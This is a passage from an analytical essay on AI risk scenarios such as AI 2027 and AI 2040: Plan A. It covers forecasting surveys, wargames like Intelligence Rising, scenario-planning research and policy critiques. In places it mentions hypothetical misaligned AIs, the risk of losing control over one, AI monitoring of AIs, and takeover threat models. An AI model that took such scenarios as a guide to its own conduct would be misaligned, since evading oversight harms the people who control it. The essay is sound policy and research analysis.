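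*AI 2027* easily meets the second half of that definition. Its authors graded it as a list of dated numbers, it reminded Marcus of a thriller, and Huang read it as a future that felt inevitable. But any famous text gets several readings, and the harder requirement is that the groups do some work together with it. The best example of this is the argument about the grades, where the dated numbers served the same purpose as the museum's records. The authors and their critics on Second Thoughts disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was coming, but they compared reality with the same set of dates and argued over the same figure for uplift.

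Joint work between the AI safety community and people outside it is harder to find. *AI 2027* therefore seems to be a boundary object for forecasters and the critics willing to argue in their terms. For most other readers, it seems to be just a well-known story.

### What researchers believed in 2020

The AI safety community had common stories well before *AI 2027*, and one survey measured how far its researchers agreed about them. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers at the main organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the cause:

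- A single hostile AI quickly takes over, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Many influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like".
- AIs pursue easily measured goals and people lose some influence for good, as in the first part of the same essay.
- People fight a war that developments in AI helped to bring about or make worse.
- Someone misuses AI on purpose.

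Respondents could also put probability on "other scenarios".

The median answers for all five scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, but most individual respondents considered some scenarios much more likely than others. Of the respondents, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the *Superintelligence* scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

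Clarke and colleagues supplied a yardstick for this spread. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average answer for any option would have been 1/6. One camp would have been 5/6 away from that average and the other five 1/6 away, so the average distance would have been 1/6 × 5/6 + 5/6 × 1/6, or about 28 percentage points. The actual average distances were between 9 and 18 points, a third to two thirds of the way to complete polarisation. The respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

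In 2020 the community shared a vocabulary for AI catastrophes, but not beliefs about which one to expect. The vocabulary was common enough that 75 people could answer a question that used parts of a blog post as its options, but it was loose. Clarke and colleagues regretted the label "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios and most people remember only one. A LessWrong reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* noticed that its definition of an AI catastrophe would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI could have prevented if anyone had built it. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases, but agreed that they should have told the respondents.

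The most interesting answer may be the one for "other scenarios", which had the highest median, at 20%. Most of the futures that respondents described under it had no public write-up, so researchers who argue only about published stories will miss a good part of what worries their colleagues. The survey revealed some of these worries, but Clarke and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so the results show only roughly where researchers disagree. They also ran the survey almost five years before *AI 2027* appeared, so its results can't show whether a much more detailed story brought researchers' views closer together.

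### How a community comes to share its methods

If members of the community disagreed this much about outcomes, something else must hold it together. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by ideas such as effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and concern for the far future, have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examine four areas where it forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

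Ahmed and colleagues begin their account with an imagined student. She worries about the ethics of computing, joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, and spends time on the forums. Because of what she learned there, she takes a job building language models, and she keeps reading the community's papers in the evenings. Her friends, career and sources of knowledge now all come from the same community. They conclude that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that understanding this is essential to judging the community's claims.

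*AI 2027* appeared the following year and fits the pattern closely. It is a forecast, its authors and critics argued about it on the forums, people came to AI safety through it, and the team offered prizes for alternatives. It also fits the survey, because shared methods can lead people to treat the same questions as important without giving the same answers. Ahmed and colleagues interpret how the community works but don't measure how alike its members think. A similar account would probably fit many young scientific fields. A climate science student, for example, might also find her friends, job and reading in one place. Ahmed and colleagues' stronger point is that this community's ideas now reach officials and journalists who took no part in the arguments that produced them.

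### How a tabletop exercise works

People read a written scenario individually, but in a tabletop exercise a group plays through one together, with each person speaking for a government, a company or some other actor. *Rehearsing the future* gives the usual argument for such exercises, which is that people respond badly to real crises because governments, companies and researchers have had little practice at coordinating.

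The best-documented example for AI is Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed from 2018 onwards. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. The players split into four teams, usually of two or three people. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. In one version the teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent.
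2. In each round, every team divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which advances in AI depend on which others.
3. Each team also chooses two policy actions of any kind it can think of. The limit of two forces players to neglect something, as real leaders have to.
4. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep some of them secret.
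5. A facilitator works out what happens, using each team's score for budget and for military, cultural and cyber power, along with some dice and a good deal of judgement. The facilitator then tells the players the news, and the next round begins.
6. The game ends around the arrival of "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and there are some conditions under which everybody loses.

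If the American team spends its two actions on export controls and a treaty while the Chinese team secretly steals Alphabet's model, the Americans may negotiate for several rounds before they discover they have lost their lead. They then have to decide what to do in front of the people who deceived them. A reader of *AI 2027*, by contrast, learns of the theft of Agent-2 in a sentence and already knows that it matters.

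The exercises that the AI Futures Project ran for *AI 2027* start later, in the middle of the crisis. The project used what happened in them to help write a story, whereas Intelligence Rising was designed mainly to teach. Both take about half a day. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

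Teams often stole one another's model weights or research secrets, and the facilitators count this among the most common events in all their games. Companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it internally. Players usually formed national blocs, and a losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Much of this resembles *AI 2027*, but the resemblance may not show that the plot is realistic, because people with similar training and worries made both games, and many of the players had similar training and worries too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who helped design the game also push its stories in particular directions.

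Teams in Intelligence Rising often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, whereas *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a longer lead than the leading American company really had at the end of 2025. The game's rules may explain the close finishes, since four evenly matched teams will tend to finish near each other. Still, anyone who had seen a dozen games end this way would have had a reason to question the story's single leader.

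### What players learn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs can change a lot. In their experience, playing makes it normal to discuss enormous change from AI, which many professionals would otherwise find too speculative to bring up at work. Players also become humbler about planning after other teams wreck their plans. Early rounds tend to focus on privacy, disinformation and bias, and later rounds on catastrophe.

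The facilitators acknowledge that all of this comes from their impressions during and just after the games. The three wrote down their lessons separately before comparing them, with a fourth researcher leading the process. But they had exchanged notes for years, and they had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules would also produce the shift towards catastrophe, since the AI grows more dangerous every round. To show that players had learned something, the researchers would need to know what players thought beforehand and whether they still thought differently months later.

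Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, called role-play promising on the basis of "preliminary findings" from more than 30 events. In 2024 the team still described its study of players, with surveys and interviews, as forthcoming. The facilitators' impression that players learn from the games is plausible, since a good argument can change people's minds, but without that study the case for the games as teaching tools rests on the judgement of the people who run them.

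A game can also leave a group with a shared picture of a rival country that nobody from that country has checked. The facilitators believe that playing a rival builds empathy. They also noticed that the players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were less comfortable playing China, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The Chinese team tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American one. Over the years the facilitators grew more accepting of China "winning", provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may be right, but they had mostly watched Western players' idea of China.

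### Is the process worth more than the text?

Many people who make scenarios think that making one teaches more than reading one, because an author has to choose each event over others and so learns which alternatives failed and why, while a reader sees only the events that were chosen. One of those failed alternatives is the good ending that the AI Futures Project could not make believable. Players in an exercise learn some of this too. If a treaty collapses, the player who proposed it can ask the player who broke it what would have saved it.

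This seems right about depth, but it neglects reach. Most games of Intelligence Rising had 8 to 12 players, and the five played at conferences had between 20 and 60 each. That makes roughly 400 to 750 players in four years, if nobody played twice. The players were also unusual. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conferences were effective altruism conferences. A written scenario can also reach people such as a civil servant who has never heard of effective altruism and doesn't have a free afternoon for a game.

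The two are also less separate than the argument suggests, because a game needs a text to start from, and *AI 2027* was heavily influenced by games. A reader can get some of a player's experience by stopping at the committee's vote on Agent-4 and writing down what each member should do before reading on.

### One story at a time

A written scenario can also hide disagreements among its writers. *AI 2027* has one timeline, but in August 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart.

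The problem gets worse across scenarios, because readers usually meet them as separate, complete stories. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and institutions to adopt AI slowly, however fast it improves. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe competition pushing institutions to rely on AI until people have little influence left. Each story is persuasive on its own. Readers have to compare them to notice that they disagree largely about how fast institutions will adopt AI. They might then ask how much a lead of a few months would help OpenBrain if armies and companies took years to use what it built.

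Policies based on scenarios depend on the same hidden assumptions. A proposal to nationalise the leading AI companies rests on the assumption that a few companies hold most of the important technology. Nationalisation might stop a reckless company, but it would also greatly help a leader planning a coup. Someone who tested the proposal only against a scenario about reckless companies would probably miss that risk.

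One remedy is to break each scenario into claims small enough for a person to accept one and reject the next. For example, the claim that "humans remain in the loop" of military decisions means little unless a person has a place in the chain of decisions, gets the information needed to judge, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and can change the outcome by refusing. A general and an engineer might agree on everything except whether there will be enough time. That gives them something to investigate, which a general argument about human control would not. The work is laborious, though, and a neat diagram of claims can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. Breaking up the scenario also loses the story, which is why most people read it.

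People can know exactly where they disagree and still not come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for its report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The study did well at identifying where the participants disagreed, but neither side moved much. This suggests that another vivid story about the next few years would not have settled the matter, since most of the disagreement was about something else.

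### When everyone has read the same story

Even when shared beliefs are reasonable, they can make averaging people's estimates less effective at reducing error. Independent errors tend to cancel in an average, but a mistake that everyone has taken from the same story remains. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent opinions, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 75 researchers and a correlation of only 0.2, this gives 75 ÷ 15.8, or fewer than five independent opinions.

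In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested this kind of convergence by asking 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of a border, and letting some of them see other people's answers before they answered again. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. A date such as "2027" in a title could easily have the same effect on AI forecasters, though they have stronger reasons to be careful than students answering a quiz.

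People in the community know the danger of conformity. The interviewer behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others, which suggests that deference is not rare. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building its own intellectual world, the field escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. But the researchers surveyed in 2020 disagreed widely, and Kokotajlo and Lifland still do after writing a scenario together. The community shows some signs of conformity about which questions matter, and fewer about the answers. Repeating the 2020 survey would show whether that has changed since *AI 2027*.

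### Insiders and the public

Most other people do not share whatever understanding insiders have in common. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

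These surveys provide no evidence about the effect of scenarios. Anthropic's staff chose to work there, use its models every day, see unreleased ones, and gain if the company succeeds. Any of these could explain their expectations without scenarios. The gap is also not unique to one company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73% of AI experts and 23% of the American public were positive about AI's effect on jobs.

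Sacher and colleagues conclude from Anthropic's surveys that staff and the public disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how the economy works. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model, the median predicted growth rate for the American economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

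Many readers of a public scenario will therefore accept the opening chapter and the reasoning about jobs, but stop believing when progress speeds up, which in *AI 2027* happens in early 2027. A writer who wants outsiders to know where they disagree should take the most care with that part, and should explain what evidence would show whether the acceleration was happening. The grades and the METR assessment partly do this for people who follow them, but a reader who has only the story has to take the speed-up on trust.

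## Scenarios as a way to see more options

Readers who do not believe in the speed-up can still learn from a story that includes it, because the story might describe a future they had never considered or something people could do about that future. Planners valued scenarios for this reason long before anyone wrote them about AI, and the man who did most to spread the idea worked for an oil company.

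### Pierre Wack's managers

Pierre Wack led scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s and described it in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. His team's first scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low demand for oil. Wack thought them almost useless because managers already knew that the future was uncertain.

For the next set of scenarios, the team began with the managers' own expectations. Oil had been cheap and plentiful for years, and nearly everyone at Shell planned for that to continue. The team worked out what would have to happen for them to be right. Oil companies would have to keep making enormous discoveries, exporting countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted whether or not they could use the money, and nothing could go wrong with supply. Wack said this would take several miracles at once. Managers who followed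 the argument could no longer treat continued cheap oil as the cautious assumption. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

The evidence that the scenarios contributed to Shell's success in the following years, as admirers often claim, is weak. It concerns one company and comes largely from people who worked on the scenarios. Wack clearly wanted to change how managers saw their situation, which he called "the gentle art of reperceiving". By that standard, a scenario that came true but didn't change how managers thought would have failed.

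Shell's managers knew how to postpone a refinery, but had no reason to until they could imagine a shortage. Readers of AI risk scenarios often have the opposite problem. Huang could picture the future in *AI 2027*, but saw nothing in it that she could act on. A scenario can show readers a possible future, such as AI progress stalling, without showing them a possible action, such as governments keeping a register of AI chips, and vice versa.

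### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested scenario planning on students and professionals, though not with stories about AI. In 1993 the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which MBA students estimated ranges for uncertain quantities. Their ranges generally grew wider after they worked through scenarios. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because when people give a range they feel 90% sure of, the true value tends to fall outside it far more than 10% of the time.

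Schoemaker's explanation is that the conjunction fallacy, which makes people trust a detailed scenario too much, also makes them take seriously a future they would otherwise have dismissed, and this reduces their overconfidence. The effect can go too far, as it did with Tetlock's experts, who gave rival futures probabilities that added up to more than one. People can also widen a range without having a new idea, as when a student adds 10% to both ends of an estimate without thinking of anything that might cause the more extreme values.

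In a 2013 experiment with about 250 management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning weakened the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a gain or as a loss. Students who went through the full process also made decisions that were rated better than those of students who used ordinary strategic planning tools. The first result is more convincing because the wording clearly should not affect the choice. The decisions in the exercise were never carried out, so nobody could learn whether the better-rated ones would have worked.

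In field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), experts judged long-term investments in transport infrastructure before and after using scenarios. Using scenarios had no general effect on how confident the experts were. They became more or less favorable to an investment depending on how it fared in the scenario they used, and those who used several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

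The last study matters most for AI. If experts favour whatever pays off in the scenario they have just read, then someone who reads only *AI 2027* will probably favour whatever would help against OpenBrain. Someone who reads several contrasting scenarios should lean towards measures that people can expand or reverse. But the experts were judging investments that the researchers had given them, and none of the three studies counted how many new options people thought of. It would be easy to find out by running the before-and-after test on readers of *AI 2027*, readers of a set of contrasting futures, and people who read neither.

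### How to build a set of futures

People have written contrasting futures of this kind for AI, usually by listing uncertainties and combining their possible outcomes. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, updates a set the office made in 2023. The original team chose five uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They compared the outcomes with one another and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

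The old set of scenarios treated job losses and the spread of AI as a single uncertainty. The team separated them in the new set, which allowed for more futures. In "Augmented Growth", AI matches most people at most intellectual tasks, and labour markets adapt. In "Transformation Economy", AI is about equally capable, but it pushes people out of most tasks and much of the profit goes abroad. AI progress slows in two of the other scenarios and takes off in the last, where misaligned systems pose severe risks.

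The office leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test their own policies in each scenario. An official with a retraining programme might find that it works well in "Augmented Growth" but is almost pointless in "Take-Off". The office reports that departments across government have used the earlier set of scenarios, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show that the scenarios changed any policy.

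*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also has five scenarios, each with two endings. Its method was more mechanical at the start. The Centre listed 25 factors, cut them to nine yes-or-no questions (for example, whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold), and considered all 512 combinations of answers. It then discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest.

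Some of the rules for discarding combinations eliminate many at once. The team ruled out an arms race between America and China in which AI cannot automate AI research, because it thought governments would not see AI as so urgent without that automation. This rule eliminated 128 of the 512 combinations, because it excludes one pair of answers to two of the nine questions. The judgement is open to doubt, since governments could start a costly race merely because they expect automation.

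Another rule removed futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, circulate without large-scale misuse. The team said it left these out because they were less relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. That is a reasonable choice for a report about risks, but it leaves out a future in which openness goes well. One ending, "A bright winter", does include harmless open models, but AI progress has stalled in that future.

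The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that it could instead lead to a long, tense stalemate, so the team wrote both endings. Two of the twenty experts it consulted, Kokotajlo and Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so its scenarios are not wholly independent of that one.

Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, pays less attention to plot. It studies "strategic parameters", the features of the world that do most to determine how AI risk unfolds, such as when transformative AI arrives, how fast it improves afterwards and how hard alignment is. In 2024 its researchers compared three broad strategies (developing AI cooperatively, seeking a national lead and a global moratorium) by asking under what conditions each would work. A moratorium, for instance, looks better the harder alignment is. Unlike the British set, this comparison ties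 each action to a kind of future, but it gives little sense of who would have to persuade whom, or in what order.

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Kokotajlo and colleagues follow one chain of events, so readers see a decision arrive with its deadline and pressures. But that decision, whether to keep using Agent-4, is essentially the only one, and it doesn't cover most of what governments might have prepared years earlier. AI progress also stalls in no branch of the story, whereas it slows in two of the British office's five scenarios. A European official would find more possible actions in the Brussels set, but an adviser to an American president might learn more from the committee's vote in *AI 2027*.

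### What *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes

The positive vision that Kokotajlo had promised Huang became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes five ways for the United States to respond to the approach of superintelligence. Plan A is a deal with China to slow down. Plan B is to sabotage rivals to buy time. Plan C is for the leading company to use up its lead on safety work, roughly as in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut down frontier development. *AI 2040* tells the story of Plan A year by year.

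Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as, at its most basic, an arms control deal. It works roughly like this:

1. In 2029, after an election fought largely over AI, the American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. China shares many of America's fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie suits it.
2. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each other's auditors can inspect.
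3. AI companies publish how they train their models and what their research teams are doing, which the authors call "total research transparency". Customers' conversations stay private. Without secrets to protect their lead, the front-runners lose it, and dozens of companies catch up.
4. The governments raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, they stop raising it for several years. They keep the AIs in guarded data centres, have other AIs watch them, and put them to work on alignment.
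5. All sides prepare to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. This is "mutually assured compute destruction".
6. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear launches. Superintelligence follows.

The fifth step sounds the strangest. Kokotajlo explained it in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Computing power would keep accumulating during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, companies could race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. Destroying the new data centres would return the world roughly to where it was when the deal began.

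Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, gives three reasons for not waiting longer than about a decade. Arms control treaties tend to lapse. Auditors would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, but a secret project using the rest might reach dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms would also improve until small laboratories could train dangerous systems, and no auditor could police them.

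Life still changes quickly during the slowdown. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, after adjusting for falling prices. Governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year. Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely defends the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks these figures are too optimistic. He argues that the plan's recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. That seems right for the chip controls but less so for the dividend, which depends on growth for its funding.

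### A recommendation with predictions inside it

*AI 2027* was meant to be an accurate forecast, whereas *AI 2040* describes a future meant to be good. In their launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation and say only that it is plausible enough to aim for. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives its Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe.

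The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the deal and predicts what would happen if they did. Alexander says the rule behind the story is that America makes only good choices while everyone else behaves realistically, including a China that cheats when it can. If governments don't adopt the deal, nobody will be able to grade most of these predictions as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, because what happens without the deal will be very weak evidence of what it would have done.

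Other people can still dispute the predictions one by one. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely agreed with the advice, but gave only about 70% to the prediction that the plan would produce many roughly equal AIs with different values. A commenter on Mowshowitz's LessWrong post, apparently a member of the team, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by 2040 at about 50%. If that figure and Kokotajlo's 15% are both right, at least 70% of those failures must end without total catastrophe, since at most 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 30%, can end in one. The plan would then depend heavily on its measures for making progress reversible, which are among its least tested ideas.

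Mixing advice with prediction also makes the story hard to interpret. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped improve the drafts, objected that readers can't easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. For example, a reader could easily take the date in the title, 2040, for a target. Alexander says the intelligence explosion follows soon after the 2040 handover for "narrative flow", and that people should wait if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team said they wished they had separated description and advice better, and called the difficulty inherent in the format.

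### What the critics said

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, described a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't, and found the whole scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to begin. Mowshowitz disagrees with him about superintelligence but accepts that anyone who doesn't expect it soon should oppose Plan A, because it would have real downsides and no real benefits.

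Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, raised the objection most relevant to options. He argued that a scenario's readers have to reason within its fixed assumptions, and that its authors can easily favour an outcome. He said governments should draft strategies that leave room to change course. He also feared that audits and shutdown powers would give states tools for repression.

The team replied that Plan A would leave far more room for trial and error than a race would, since people would gain about ten years to test AIs and rules. They added that the American government can already commandeer or block AI companies, and that transparency would let the public see how it used that power. A commenter on the reply pointed out that mandatory transparency is still a very large change to make at once, so someone could think the plan commits people to too much at the start without misrepresenting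 it. The fairest summary seems to be that Plan A keeps many options open after the deal, but governments must give up several to enter it and can't run a small trial first.

Others accepted the danger but doubted the plan. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but expected AIs and people working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He hoped that trying Plan A would produce evidence that pushed governments towards a shutdown. Tom Davidson compared the computing power that builds up during the deal to dry tinder, because companies could quickly switch it to forbidden research if the rules broke down. A reader of the launch post suggested that a government which had concluded that AI companies were too powerful might simply take them over, and thought this would win more votes than any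 subtler policy in an election about AI. Nationalisation is an old idea, but it isn't among the story's five main plans, which shows that a list of alternatives can feel complete when it isn't.

Plan A gave some readers something new. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, singled out its push to spread information and access, whereas safety proposals more often keep both inside a few laboratories. The team also has suggestions for people other than presidents. Engineers could build devices to verify what data centres do, and officials could require companies to use most of their computing power for customers instead of research.

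Most people will never get that far, though. Mowshowitz predicted that public discussion would reduce the plan to about five ideas, starting with slowing down and making a deal with China, and an Axios reporter had already summarised it as "slow everything down". Anyone who had already heard calls for a pause would have learned almost nothing from that summary.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also told its proposal as a story in order to test it. Its essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing any policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone is ignoring an obvious opportunity. The essay argues that many proposals fail this test. Some have no content beyond an agreeable word such as "democratic". A plan to "win the race" may not cover the year after winning, and a treaty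 may work only if countries never look for ways to cheat.

The essay's clearest example is liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a liability law is in force when OpenBrain has to decide whether to continue with Agent-4 and risk losing control, or stop and lose the race. The prospect of paying damages later does little to change that choice, because after a takeover nobody would be left to sue.

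Testing a plan in a scenario mostly removes options, but it can also add them. While writing *AI 2040*, the team wanted America and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They found that neither side could verify such an agreement, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. So they went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and they changed their minds about what governments should do now. They might never have done so if they had only argued for a treaty in the abstract.

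The result of the test depends on the story chosen. Liability fails in *AI 2027* because the outcome depends on one company's secret use of one AI. In a world where criminals misuse widely available models, which is closer to the British office's "Open Frontier", the threat of damages might make companies more careful about what they release. The essay concedes that the choice of story matters and treats the resulting argument about which future is likelier as a benefit. But a group that tests every policy against the same story will keep discarding measures that only matter in other futures, and may eventually forget them. Testing each policy against a whole set of scenarios, as the British office intends, would guard against this.

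One of the essay's readers also objected that leaders sometimes act from pride or on a whim, whereas the test is whether every actor is following its incentives. The essay sensibly allows irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it, but a writer can always find a reason for an irrational act that suits the plot.

The method also favours people with time. The team spent most of a year on *AI 2040*. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, decided after some initial scepticism that it was the best plan available for a hard problem. He may be right, but part of its advantage is that almost no other plan has been written in the same detail. Alexander wants it to serve as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a policy on AI, people ask whether it leads to an outcome at least as good. Politicians should be able to say what they hope to achieve, but a voter who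 applied this test strictly would reject a modest, useful rule because nobody had worked out its effects up to 2040.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, seems aware of the problem. The day after Plan A came out, he asked for rival scenarios in equal detail, including an indefinite halt, a plan in which America regulates itself first and seeks a treaty later, limits on countries' chip stocks, and a single international project. He also wanted variations on Plan A, such as one that answers Davidson by restricting computing power more and algorithms less. Readers could then compare detailed plans, whereas today they can mostly compare Plan A only with summaries of the alternatives.

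### Finding the futures that nobody has written

Larsen's list consists of plans already proposed in the debate. Another way to find futures that a debate has skipped is to divide up all the possibilities and see which ones nobody has discussed. "AI Survival Stories" (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, does this. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

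| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Where someone has told it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | "Plateau" (Centre for Future Generations); "Slow Burn" (Government Office for Science) |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make it so | Plan S, in outline |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people | *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending; the end of Plan A |
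| Oversight | People can detect and disable a dangerous AI | The guarded data centres of Plan A |

The table suggests that a lasting ban is the survival story that most needs a detailed scenario. It also shows that Plan A relies on three of the four stories in turn, as governments hold AI back for a time, then control it, then align it.

Cappelen and colleagues also use the stories to estimate risk. Humanity dies only if all four stories fail, so someone who gives each a 50% chance of holding, assuming the previous ones have failed, should estimate the risk at 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Someone who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. People who disagree about the total can then see which story they disagree about, and each story calls for different work. For example, a person who counts on a technical plateau has little reason to fund alignment research. But the scheme covers only survival,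 so it counts the slowdown ending, in which a small committee holds power over everyone, as a success.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan looked for a gap in people's attitudes to AI. Some people expect superintelligence to remake the world, while defenders of the status quo doubt that much needs to change. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but don't think this requires superintelligence. They think it will keep improving quickly, but that its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations adapt. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence.

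Their answer leads to different actions. They want to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience, its ability to absorb attacks and failures, the most neglected defence against AI risks. These measures would help little in either ending of *AI 2027*, because ordinary institutions hardly matter once superintelligence exists. Lifland would presumably reply that this is why resilience is inadequate. That reply is strong if superintelligence arrives within a few years, but much weaker if AI stays very capable but short of superintelligence for a decade, as it does under Plan A, where governments would need resilient institutions throughout the 2030s.

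Kapoor and colleagues argue for resilience but have not written a scenario. The closest published one is "Decentralised mayhem", the darker ending of "Plateau" in the Brussels set. In it, someone removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and automated attacks cripple retailers and local governments. NATO and the European Union build the defences they needed only after the attacks. A writer could use a scenario to examine resilience by moving those defences to 2026 and working out who would have paid for them before anything had gone wrong.

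## Causal layered analysis, applied to AI 2027

*AI 2027* assumes that ordinary institutions hardly matter once superintelligence exists. This assumption doesn't appear in any of the scenario's dates or numbers, and readers can absorb it along with the plot. Sohail Inayatullah designed causal layered analysis (CLA) to uncover assumptions like this.

The idea behind it is that the way people frame a problem affects which solutions they consider and whom they expect to act. Inayatullah sorts framings into four levels:

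| Level | What people discuss | Typical solution | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | Headlines, trends and numbers | A quick fix | Governments or companies |
| Systemic causes | Economic, technological, political and historical causes | New policies and institutions | Partnerships between groups |
| Worldview | The assumptions that make those causes seem natural | A change in how people think | People and voluntary associations |
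| Myth or metaphor | Deep stories and images with emotional force | A new story | Leaders and artists |

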